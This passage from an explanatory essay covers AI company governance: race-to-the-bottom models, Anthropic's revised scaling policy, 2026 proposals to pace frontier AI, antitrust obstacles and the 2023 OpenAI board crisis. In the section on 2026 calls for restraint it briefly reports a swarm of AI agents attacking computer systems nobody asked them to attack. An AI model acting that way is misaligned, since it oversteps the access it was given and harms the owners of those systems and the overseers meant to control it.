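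The effect can be large. Suppose twenty groups of altruists are considering whether to start an AI company, and the true value of doing so is −1. With the same errors as before, about three of them will wrongly judge it worthwhile and go ahead. If those three later vote on whether to continue, and nobody has learned anything new, they will all vote to continue. The other seventeen, who were right, won't vote, because they never started a company. This can happen without anyone being greedy or dishonest.

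Leaders of these companies may also deceive themselves, because they have a lot to gain from believing that they should carry on. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how, in September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for potentially record-breaking share sales while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Leaders also stand to gain fame, influence and a place in history, which would tempt even a manager who owned no shares.

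If the five companies' estimates were even slightly too optimistic, by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one made the bad launch would rise from 58% to 84%. The chance that a majority vote approved it would rise from 3% to 17%, because voting cannot remove a bias that the voters share.

Whether the leaders do deceive themselves is harder to establish. Armstrong observed that researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them defended their work with internal reviews and reviews by like-minded colleagues. This is an example of people protecting their own field, but it does not show that they were wrong about the risk.

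Employees of AI companies disagree about how seriously their leaders take the risks. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned about extinction. If he is right, the people with the most to gain are not simply persuading themselves that AI is safe. But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Critics quoted by Axios suspect that companies' warnings about AI are a sales pitch, meant to raise valuations and attract rules that favour large companies. Axios' reporters doubted this after months of conversations with increasingly frightened insiders.

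Leaders may find "AI is safer if we build it" more tempting to believe than "AI is safe", because it lets them admit the danger and keep their jobs. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That fear is convenient, but it may still be well founded. Showing self-deception would take more specific evidence, such as leaders growing more confident in their own company's safety work as their shares rose in value, while outside assessments stayed the same. Without such evidence, self-deception remains a reasonable suspicion. The selection effect needs less proof, because it follows from people choosing where to work.

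### Whether managers may take the risk for everyone

Even managers with the right values and an accurate estimate of the risk might not be entitled to make the decision. A doctor who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent. If an AI company accepts a 10% chance of killing everyone, it makes a comparable decision for eight billion people, almost none of whom it has asked.

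Requiring everyone's consent cannot be right, since a single refusal would block any project. People also constantly impose small risks on one another, for example by driving. But drivers all benefit from the roads and expose one another to roughly similar dangers, under laws that voters can change, and insurance can pay for most of the damage. An existential risk of the size Hubinger described is far larger, and no driver could justify a one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian by saying that cars are useful.

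Defenders of going ahead can reply that delay also imposes risks on people without their consent. If AI would cure a disease in five years, the people who die of it while a company waits never agreed to the wait. This is a serious argument, and Jones's figures for longer lives show how much risk it could justify. It also shows that people's interests conflict, since a dying patient might gladly accept a risk that would be terrible for a healthy child.

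Income divides people in the same way. Under the assumption in the middle row of Jones's table, his formula implies that someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes $80,000 should accept at most 0.8%. Well-paid managers who applied their own preferences to humanity would be too cautious for many poor people, but if they applied the preferences of the poor, they would endanger others against their will. Managers could get a single answer by adding up everyone's welfare, but that would not mean that people had agreed to the risk.

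Bostrom and colleagues consider letting everyone affected by a project vote on it. In their example, two of the three parties able to act think a project is worthwhile, but almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve the project, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote might be morally preferable. Managers could at least ask themselves whether their project would win a wider vote. That would be a useful check on an optimist, but managers who want to proceed may imagine that the public agrees with them, and future generations cannot vote.

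Managers who doubt their own authority can ask governments to decide. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place (Fortune, 2026). Governments have a better claim than a company to impose risks on their own citizens, who can usually remove them from office, but no such claim over the citizens of other countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country follows only its own laws, the unilateralist's curse recurs among nations, and the most optimistic government decides for the rest.

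## Competition between companies that mean well

A manager who thinks a project is too dangerous can cancel it, but that may only let another company take the lead. Fear of this can make every company less careful, even if none of them wants to be reckless.

### How a race cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its talent and resources) and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

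A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth *1 − e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. That would give the follower almost an 80% chance of success, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get from letting the leader win. So the leader has to cut its safety too, and the follower responds again. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less to it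 than the 0.2 it already gets from the leader's 40% chance of success.

The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have done better if the leader had won at complete safety.

In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.2 or below. If neither team cares who wins, neither gains by cutting safety, so both can choose complete safety.

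The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood.

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The 39% risk is also surprising, because those teams barely mind losing. In that case, weak teams cut their precautions heavily, which brings the scores so close together that a tiny further cut can decide the winner. More competitors also raise the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams that know nobody's capabilities face a 60% risk, while two face none.

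Two benevolent companies can have high enmity without hating each other if each expects the other to use AI to concentrate power. Even at zero enmity, distrust about precautions can do harm. Suppose the leader, still 0.2 ahead, wrongly believes that the follower has cut its safety to 0.6. An altruistic leader will then choose a safety level just under 0.8 to be sure of winning, because an 80% chance of success is better for humanity than 60%. If the follower has in fact chosen complete safety, the leader's mistake creates a 20% risk.

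Real companies make repeated choices over several years. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a participant ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that participant won or tied. Participants took more risks when they fell behind. Because the setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, the experiment is weaker evidence about dangers that everyone shares.

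Later theory also casts doubt on the benefits of ignorance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared danger. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, probably because a firm will not hold back for long unless it can see its rival doing the same.

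### "If we stop, someone less careful leads"

Many people who work on AI they consider dangerous defend doing so with a replacement argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a clear version. If one developer paused while others pressed on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful ones could no longer carry out their safety work. The argument needs four premises:

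1. If the company stopped, its rivals would carry on at much the same speed.
2. Whoever took its place would be less careful.
3. The company's presence does not make the race much faster or more dangerous.
4. The company will stay more careful than its rivals while competing with them.

When all four hold, the argument is sound, and a company that quit would make the world less safe. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it finished first, its only rival would run a 15% risk, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5%, and it would rise to 15% if the careful company left. But if the careful company's presence makes both hurry, adding three percentage points to each risk, the overall risk is 15.5% and the company should leave. Its safety research might also lower the rival's risk, which would be a reason to stay. Nobody can measure these effects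 well, and they can easily outweigh the difference in care between the two companies.

Every company can justify competing by arguing that its rivals would continue without it and that it is the most careful. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, barring ties. But all five may be right that their rivals would continue, since none can stop the other four by leaving.

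*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a model of two countries that applies just as well to two companies. In the model, the winner causes no catastrophe if it held back, and avoids one 85% of the time if it raced. The table adds three assumptions: the companies are evenly matched, a company that races against a rival that holds back wins 80% of the time, and losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.7, compared with 1 for winning without one.

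| Expected value to the company | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Company races | 0.82 | 0.72 |

A company does better by racing if its rival races and by holding back if its rival holds back. So two companies can each be right not to stop alone, although both would gain by stopping together. A more valuable prize makes the problem worse. If losing safely were worth less than 0.6, each company would race even against a rival that held back.

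The replacement argument also sets no limit on how much danger is acceptable. A company that followed it would carry on even if it put its own risk at 40% and its rival's at 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead governments to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

### Whether a careful leader raises everyone's standards

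In response to the worry that joining a race makes it worse, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can start a "race to the top". In his account, the company shows that responsible practices are possible, and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

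There is some evidence that companies imitate each other. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. According to Amodei, the White House and AI companies advocated similar steps across the industry in an accord later that month. But the recruitment story comes from the head of the company it makes look good, and rivals may be interested in a practice without adopting it.

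Anthropic's policy suggests which safety practices will spread. If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Companies that behave this way will copy one another's inexpensive improvements but will be much less willing to copy a six-month wait, even though the worst risks may require a wait.

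Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei expects good practices to make the risk very small, and someone who shares that expectation can reasonably accept the trade. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether the safety practices that companies copy from one another are good enough.

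### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a stronger protection against competitive pressure. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, grouped models by danger and required stricter safeguards at each level. If safeguards fell behind capabilities, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

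The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made the tests more flexible. It also allowed up to six months between full evaluations instead of three, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company gave technical reasons for each change, and none of the changes removed the promise to pause.

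Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, did remove it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally. It gave the replacement argument as its reason, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

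Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger.

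The second promise has some merit. In the example of two companies, each would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same, and a conditional promise lets it say so. But a single competitor without good safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, and so is a lack of evidence.

Critics saw a broken commitment. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Companies that copy a leader's good practices may also follow it when it retreats from them.

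Anthropic can answer that a promise it expected to break would have misled people. It also added new duties, including risk reports every three to six months and outside reviews of some of those reports. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But every company can do that, and the original promise mattered because it limited Anthropic's discretion.

### The calls for joint restraint in 2026

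If no company will stop alone, the obvious remedy is to slow down together. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter eventually gathered 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

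On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every frontier AI company have embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that talks with authoritarian governments follow. If everyone slowed together, he argued, companies could gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

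Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. At the end of the month, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

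In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Meanwhile, Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and delayed one large training run by six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated what these steps would achieve. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that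 a company acting alone gives up little and gains little time.

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace its chief executive wanted to set. A slowdown that freezes every company's position benefits the leader, and rich companies can more easily afford costly audits. But a waiting period for unusually capable models would restrict whichever company had the strongest one. Sincere and self-interested managers could propose the same rule, so it makes more sense to judge the rule by whom it restricts than by who proposed it.

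### Why competition law gets in the way

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they cited the chiefs' public replies to Amodei and the July letter. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they say companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

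US competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to produce less is among the clearest violations. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that a restraint cannot be defended by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

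A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage. Suppose companies agreed to delay a product, and the delay cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. The subscribers would lose $240 million, and the companies could owe them $720 million. A company that delayed the same product on its own would owe them nothing.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious when companies agree to train fewer models. The companies would also save billions of dollars, and a judge cannot easily tell whether they are motivated by concern for humanity or by profit. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, argues that it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

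This suit may well fail, because the plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and publicly supporting a proposal falls short of promising to delay a product. But the risk of being sued can discourage managers from making the specific promises that would reassure their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims, but competition authorities examine several of these steps closely.

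Amodei had expected this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. They may have had different activities in mind, since sharing a method of testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. So managers can lawfully slow down alone, which puts their company at a competitive disadvantage, or ask for help from a government whose president has rejected the idea.

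### Sharing the winnings

Companies could also make losing the race less painful. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to the race model.

In the two-team race described earlier, the leader was 0.2 ahead, enmity was 0.5, and the leader won with a safety level of only 0.4. Suppose both teams pledge half of the prize, and each values donated money at 80% of money it keeps. Winning safely is now worth 0.9 instead of 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5. Because the gap between winning and losing is smaller, the leader can raise its safety to 0.72. If they pledge about 65%, it can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff then rises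 from 0.4 to 0.87, even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer runs a 60% risk of ending up with nothing.

Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining the clause, and gain more when the race is more dangerous. Most would also want to keep the clause after learning who was ahead. The exception is a leader so far in front that it would have been completely safe without the clause, because it would give up money without becoming any safer.

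In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money. And companies have to believe in the danger to sign, because a manager who thinks the risk of disaster is tiny will see a large donation and almost no benefit.

Even a profit-sharing clause that everyone trusted would remove only the enmity that comes from money. Amodei has said he opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A share of those states' profits would not make this acceptable to him.

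## How a company's commitment weakens: amoral drift and the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

A company can lose its commitments even without pressure from rivals, because its owners may sell it to someone who does not share those commitments. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) how this can happen even if most of the owners care about the resulting harm.

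### What shareholders want besides money

In a 1970 article, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that a company's executives work for its owners and should do what the owners want. He thought this generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree that executives should serve the owners, but they deny that the owners want only money. Most shares ultimately belong to ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company she part-owns to do the same. Hart and Zingales therefore argue that companies should pursue their shareholders' welfare, which includes these moral concerns, rather than market value alone.

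Friedman's followers can argue that a company should earn what it can and let shareholders do good with the proceeds, but this argument fails when the harm is part of the business. Hart and Zingales accept it for charity, since a shareholder can donate money as easily as a company can. Shareholders worried about mass shootings could spend their Walmart dividends on campaigns for gun control, but Walmart might do more good by not selling high-capacity magazines. Shareholders also couldn't use their dividends to recall a dangerous AI model.

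In their model, each shareholder gives harm to other people a weight *λ* between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for money of her own). Suppose a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage. The dirty option is worse for society, because $150 − $60 is only $90. A shareholder votes for the clean one if

*λ > extra profit ÷ harm*

which here is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. A majority who cared half as much about others as about themselves would therefore vote to pollute. If the damage were $600, a weight of just over 0.08 would be enough to stop it, so even mildly conscientious shareholders should vote against a very harmful project.

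Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, added that a vote works better when shares are more widely held, because each voter bears less of the cost of doing the right thing. In their example, the retailer Costco could stop using antibiotics in raising chickens, at a cost of 120 and with a public health benefit of 180. With three equal owners, each would lose 40 and everyone else would gain 100 on balance, so an owner needs a *λ* above 0.4 to vote yes. With a hundred equal owners, each would lose 1.2 and everyone else would gain 61.2, so a *λ* of 0.02 is enough.

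### How a takeover undoes the commitment

Wide ownership has the opposite effect when a bidder offers to buy the shares. To illustrate Hart and Zingales's mechanism, suppose shares in a careful company trade at $100. A bidder who cares only about money sees that they would be worth $120 if the company stopped being careful. He offers $110 to anyone who will sell, and announces that once he has a majority he will force out the remaining owners at $100.

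One owner has a single share and would give up $15 to prevent the harm. If the choice were hers alone, she would refuse to sell, because $15 is more than the extra $10. But there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that her decision will settle the outcome. She therefore weighs $15 × 0.001, or 1.5 cents, against $10, and sells.

Refusing to sell would not help her. If enough others sell, she ends up with $100 and the harm happens anyway. If too few sell, the bidder still has to pay those who accepted, so she could have sold for $110 and bought another share for $100. Every owner can reason this way, so they sell the company even though they might all have voted against the sale.

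Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, and it runs in only one direction. A rich benefactor who wanted to reform a careless company would have to pay $120 for each share and end up with one worth $100, so even people who want the reform would rather someone else paid for it.

A board can anticipate a takeover bid. As long as the board stays careful, a bidder stands to gain $20 a share. If the directors drop the commitment themselves, the share price rises to $120, the bidder has nothing to gain, and the directors keep their seats. A company may therefore drift without ever receiving a bid. This makes the theory hard to test, because to an outsider it will look as if management simply changed its mind.

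Hart and Zingales also say that the takeover market they describe is largely a thing of the past in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to pay holdouts much less than willing sellers. Many boards can also use a poison pill, which makes buying the company without the board's consent ruinously expensive and so in effect forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Activist investors need other shareholders' votes too. Hart and Zingales suspect that drift survives mostly because directors and fund managers believe the law obliges them to maximise share value, rather than because of hostile bids. They think this belief is mistaken, in which case better legal advice might correct it.

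Later theorists have not settled how much shareholders' consciences matter in a takeover. *Social takeovers* notes that recent arguments "point in opposite directions", and *Irresponsible Takeovers* (2025) models a bid to a limited number of shareholders, any of whom might decide whether it succeeds.

An existential risk complicates this calculation, because Hart and Zingales assume that the damage falls on other people. If the bidder's plan carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, and our owner valued her life at $10 million, avoiding the danger to herself would be worth $100,000 to her. Multiplied by her 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, that is $100, ten times what the bidder is offering, so she would refuse. If the company had so many shareholders that her chance of deciding was one in ten million, the same danger would count for only one cent, and she would sell.

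Her concern for strangers could change the answer again. At $10 million a life, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $800 trillion. Even if she gave that loss a millionth of its full weight and had only a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, it would still count for $80 in her decision. Hart and Zingales rule this out by assuming that people feel responsible for harm only in proportion to the shares they own. They cite an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call, which suggests that people avoid moral choices. But investors might not avoid a choice about human extinction in the same way, and the strength of the mechanism here depends on whether they would.

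### Employees and suppliers as the source of pressure

In 2023 nobody could have launched this kind of bid for OpenAI or Anthropic. Both were private companies with few investors, and the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had no shareholders. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but its co-founders still hold a majority of the general votes. If dispersed shareholders were the main threat, these companies should have been unusually safe from drift.

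*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the founders had protected themselves against shareholders when the threat came from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who own a large stake in a company's future profits and also provide something it cannot do without. They have more leverage than ordinary shareholders because a researcher who leaves takes her skills with her, while an unhappy shareholder can only sell to someone else, and the company keeps the money it raised.

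Start-ups are short of cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay scarce researchers partly in shares, which makes those researchers superstakeholders. Shares change how much risk an employee wants the company to take. A gamble might have an even chance of tripling the company's value or bankrupting it. An employee with only a salary gains nothing if the gamble succeeds and loses a job if it fails. A colleague with $2 million of shares ends up with either $6 million or nothing, an average gain of $1 million. If she builds AI systems, she can also find another job within weeks.

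Microsoft was a superstakeholder of another kind, because it was both an investor and a supplier. It had invested billions in OpenAI, apparently largely as credits for its own cloud computing. The Harvard chapter quotes Altman as saying that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

The theory explains persuasively why a company has to listen to the people it needs, whatever its charter says, but it is less persuasive about what those people will ask for. Hart and Zingales noted in 2022 that managers with discretion may cater to groups they work closely with. Their example, however, was employees pressing companies to stop doing business with Russia, which was not a demand for profit. Employees with valuable shares have a reason to favour risk, but they may have other reasons that matter more to them. Tying their pay to safety would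 change only their motive and leave them just as hard to replace.

### Selection by capital and talent

Capital markets can have much the same effect on an industry as drift has on a company, even if nobody changes their mind, if investors give more money to the companies that promised least. According to Jotwell, Tallarita believes a company with a perfect contract against pursuing profit would attract much less capital than one that left the question vague.

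OpenAI's early structure shows how a promise can put investors off. When it began raising money from investors in 2019, it capped their returns, and Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment. Suppose an investor sees a 1% chance that a company will return 300 times her money and a 99% chance that it will return nothing. Without a cap, her expected return is $3 for every dollar she invests. With a cap of 100 times, it is $1, which is less than she would get from a savings account. In a business where most of the expected profit comes from an unlikely, enormous success, even a cap this high removes most of the reason to invest.

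OpenAI explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit company without profit caps. OpenAI converted in October 2025. Selection by investors thus led to amoral drift, since OpenAI could have shrunk or gone without the money but changed its structure to get it.

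But investors do accept some constraints. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 without a seat on the board, and in November 2026 Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion although a trust chooses most of its directors. On this small sample, investors seem much more willing to give up votes than profits. Founders who want to keep a mission and still raise money may therefore do better to limit who controls the company than to limit what it can earn.

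A binding promise can also drive staff away. The Harvard chapter points out that researchers who doubt the warnings about AI can go to a company with fewer rules and better pay. The promise may also attract people. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that its mission had attracted her, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that co-founder Ilya Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. A company is in trouble if its staff decide to leave together, whether they joined for the mission or the money, because they take its knowledge with them and are no longer bound by its constraints.

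### The crisis of November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was about as well protected from investors as a board can be. Under the structure OpenAI set out in 2019, the nonprofit kept control of the for-profit business and received any returns above set caps. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The documents given to investors and employees opened with prominent warnings. Shareholders could not vote the directors out, and ordinarily only a fellow director or a state attorney general could sue them for neglecting the mission.

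The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre.

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, who resigned the same day, she was the only other manager who had known in advance.

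Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give a day-by-day account of what followed. By Saturday, sources said that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the board instead appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research lab.

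That same Monday, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By other counts, about 700 of 770 eventually signed. The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one. They also rejected the charge that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

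Late on Tuesday 21 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee or customer, and he thanked Microsoft's leaders for having been "ready to welcome all of us". He did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

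No court or contract had forced the directors to reverse themselves, and they still had every legal power they had held on Friday. But if they had refused and the staff had left, they would have controlled a nearly empty organisation, while the same people carried on the same research at Microsoft, which was not bound by the nonprofit's mission. Tallarita remarked that hiring Altman would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. So directors who cared only about humanity had a good reason to give in, because even a different OpenAI board might restrain Altman more than Microsoft would.

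Nobody carried out the threat, so it is impossible to know how many of the signatories would have left. The directors didn't know either when they had to decide, and they stood to lose the whole company if they guessed wrong.

### Safety or trust

Many people took the dismissal for a fight about safety. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who described a clash of cultures in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercial products, while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit's mission. On this reading, directors responsible for humanity's interests tried to slow the company down and failed because of financial pressure.

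The law firm WilmerHale came to a different conclusion after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the decision to remove Altman followed a breakdown of trust between him and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The review was thorough, but the new board had commissioned it and the public saw only a summary.

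More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jury was not asked whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but by then several of the people involved had described the episode under oath.

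Most of OpenAI's directors talked about honesty. Toner testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause", according to Newsday. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for around a year. In testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman called himself honest, spoke of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

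But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered no. McCauley also linked the board of directors' doubts about its oversight to her belief that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

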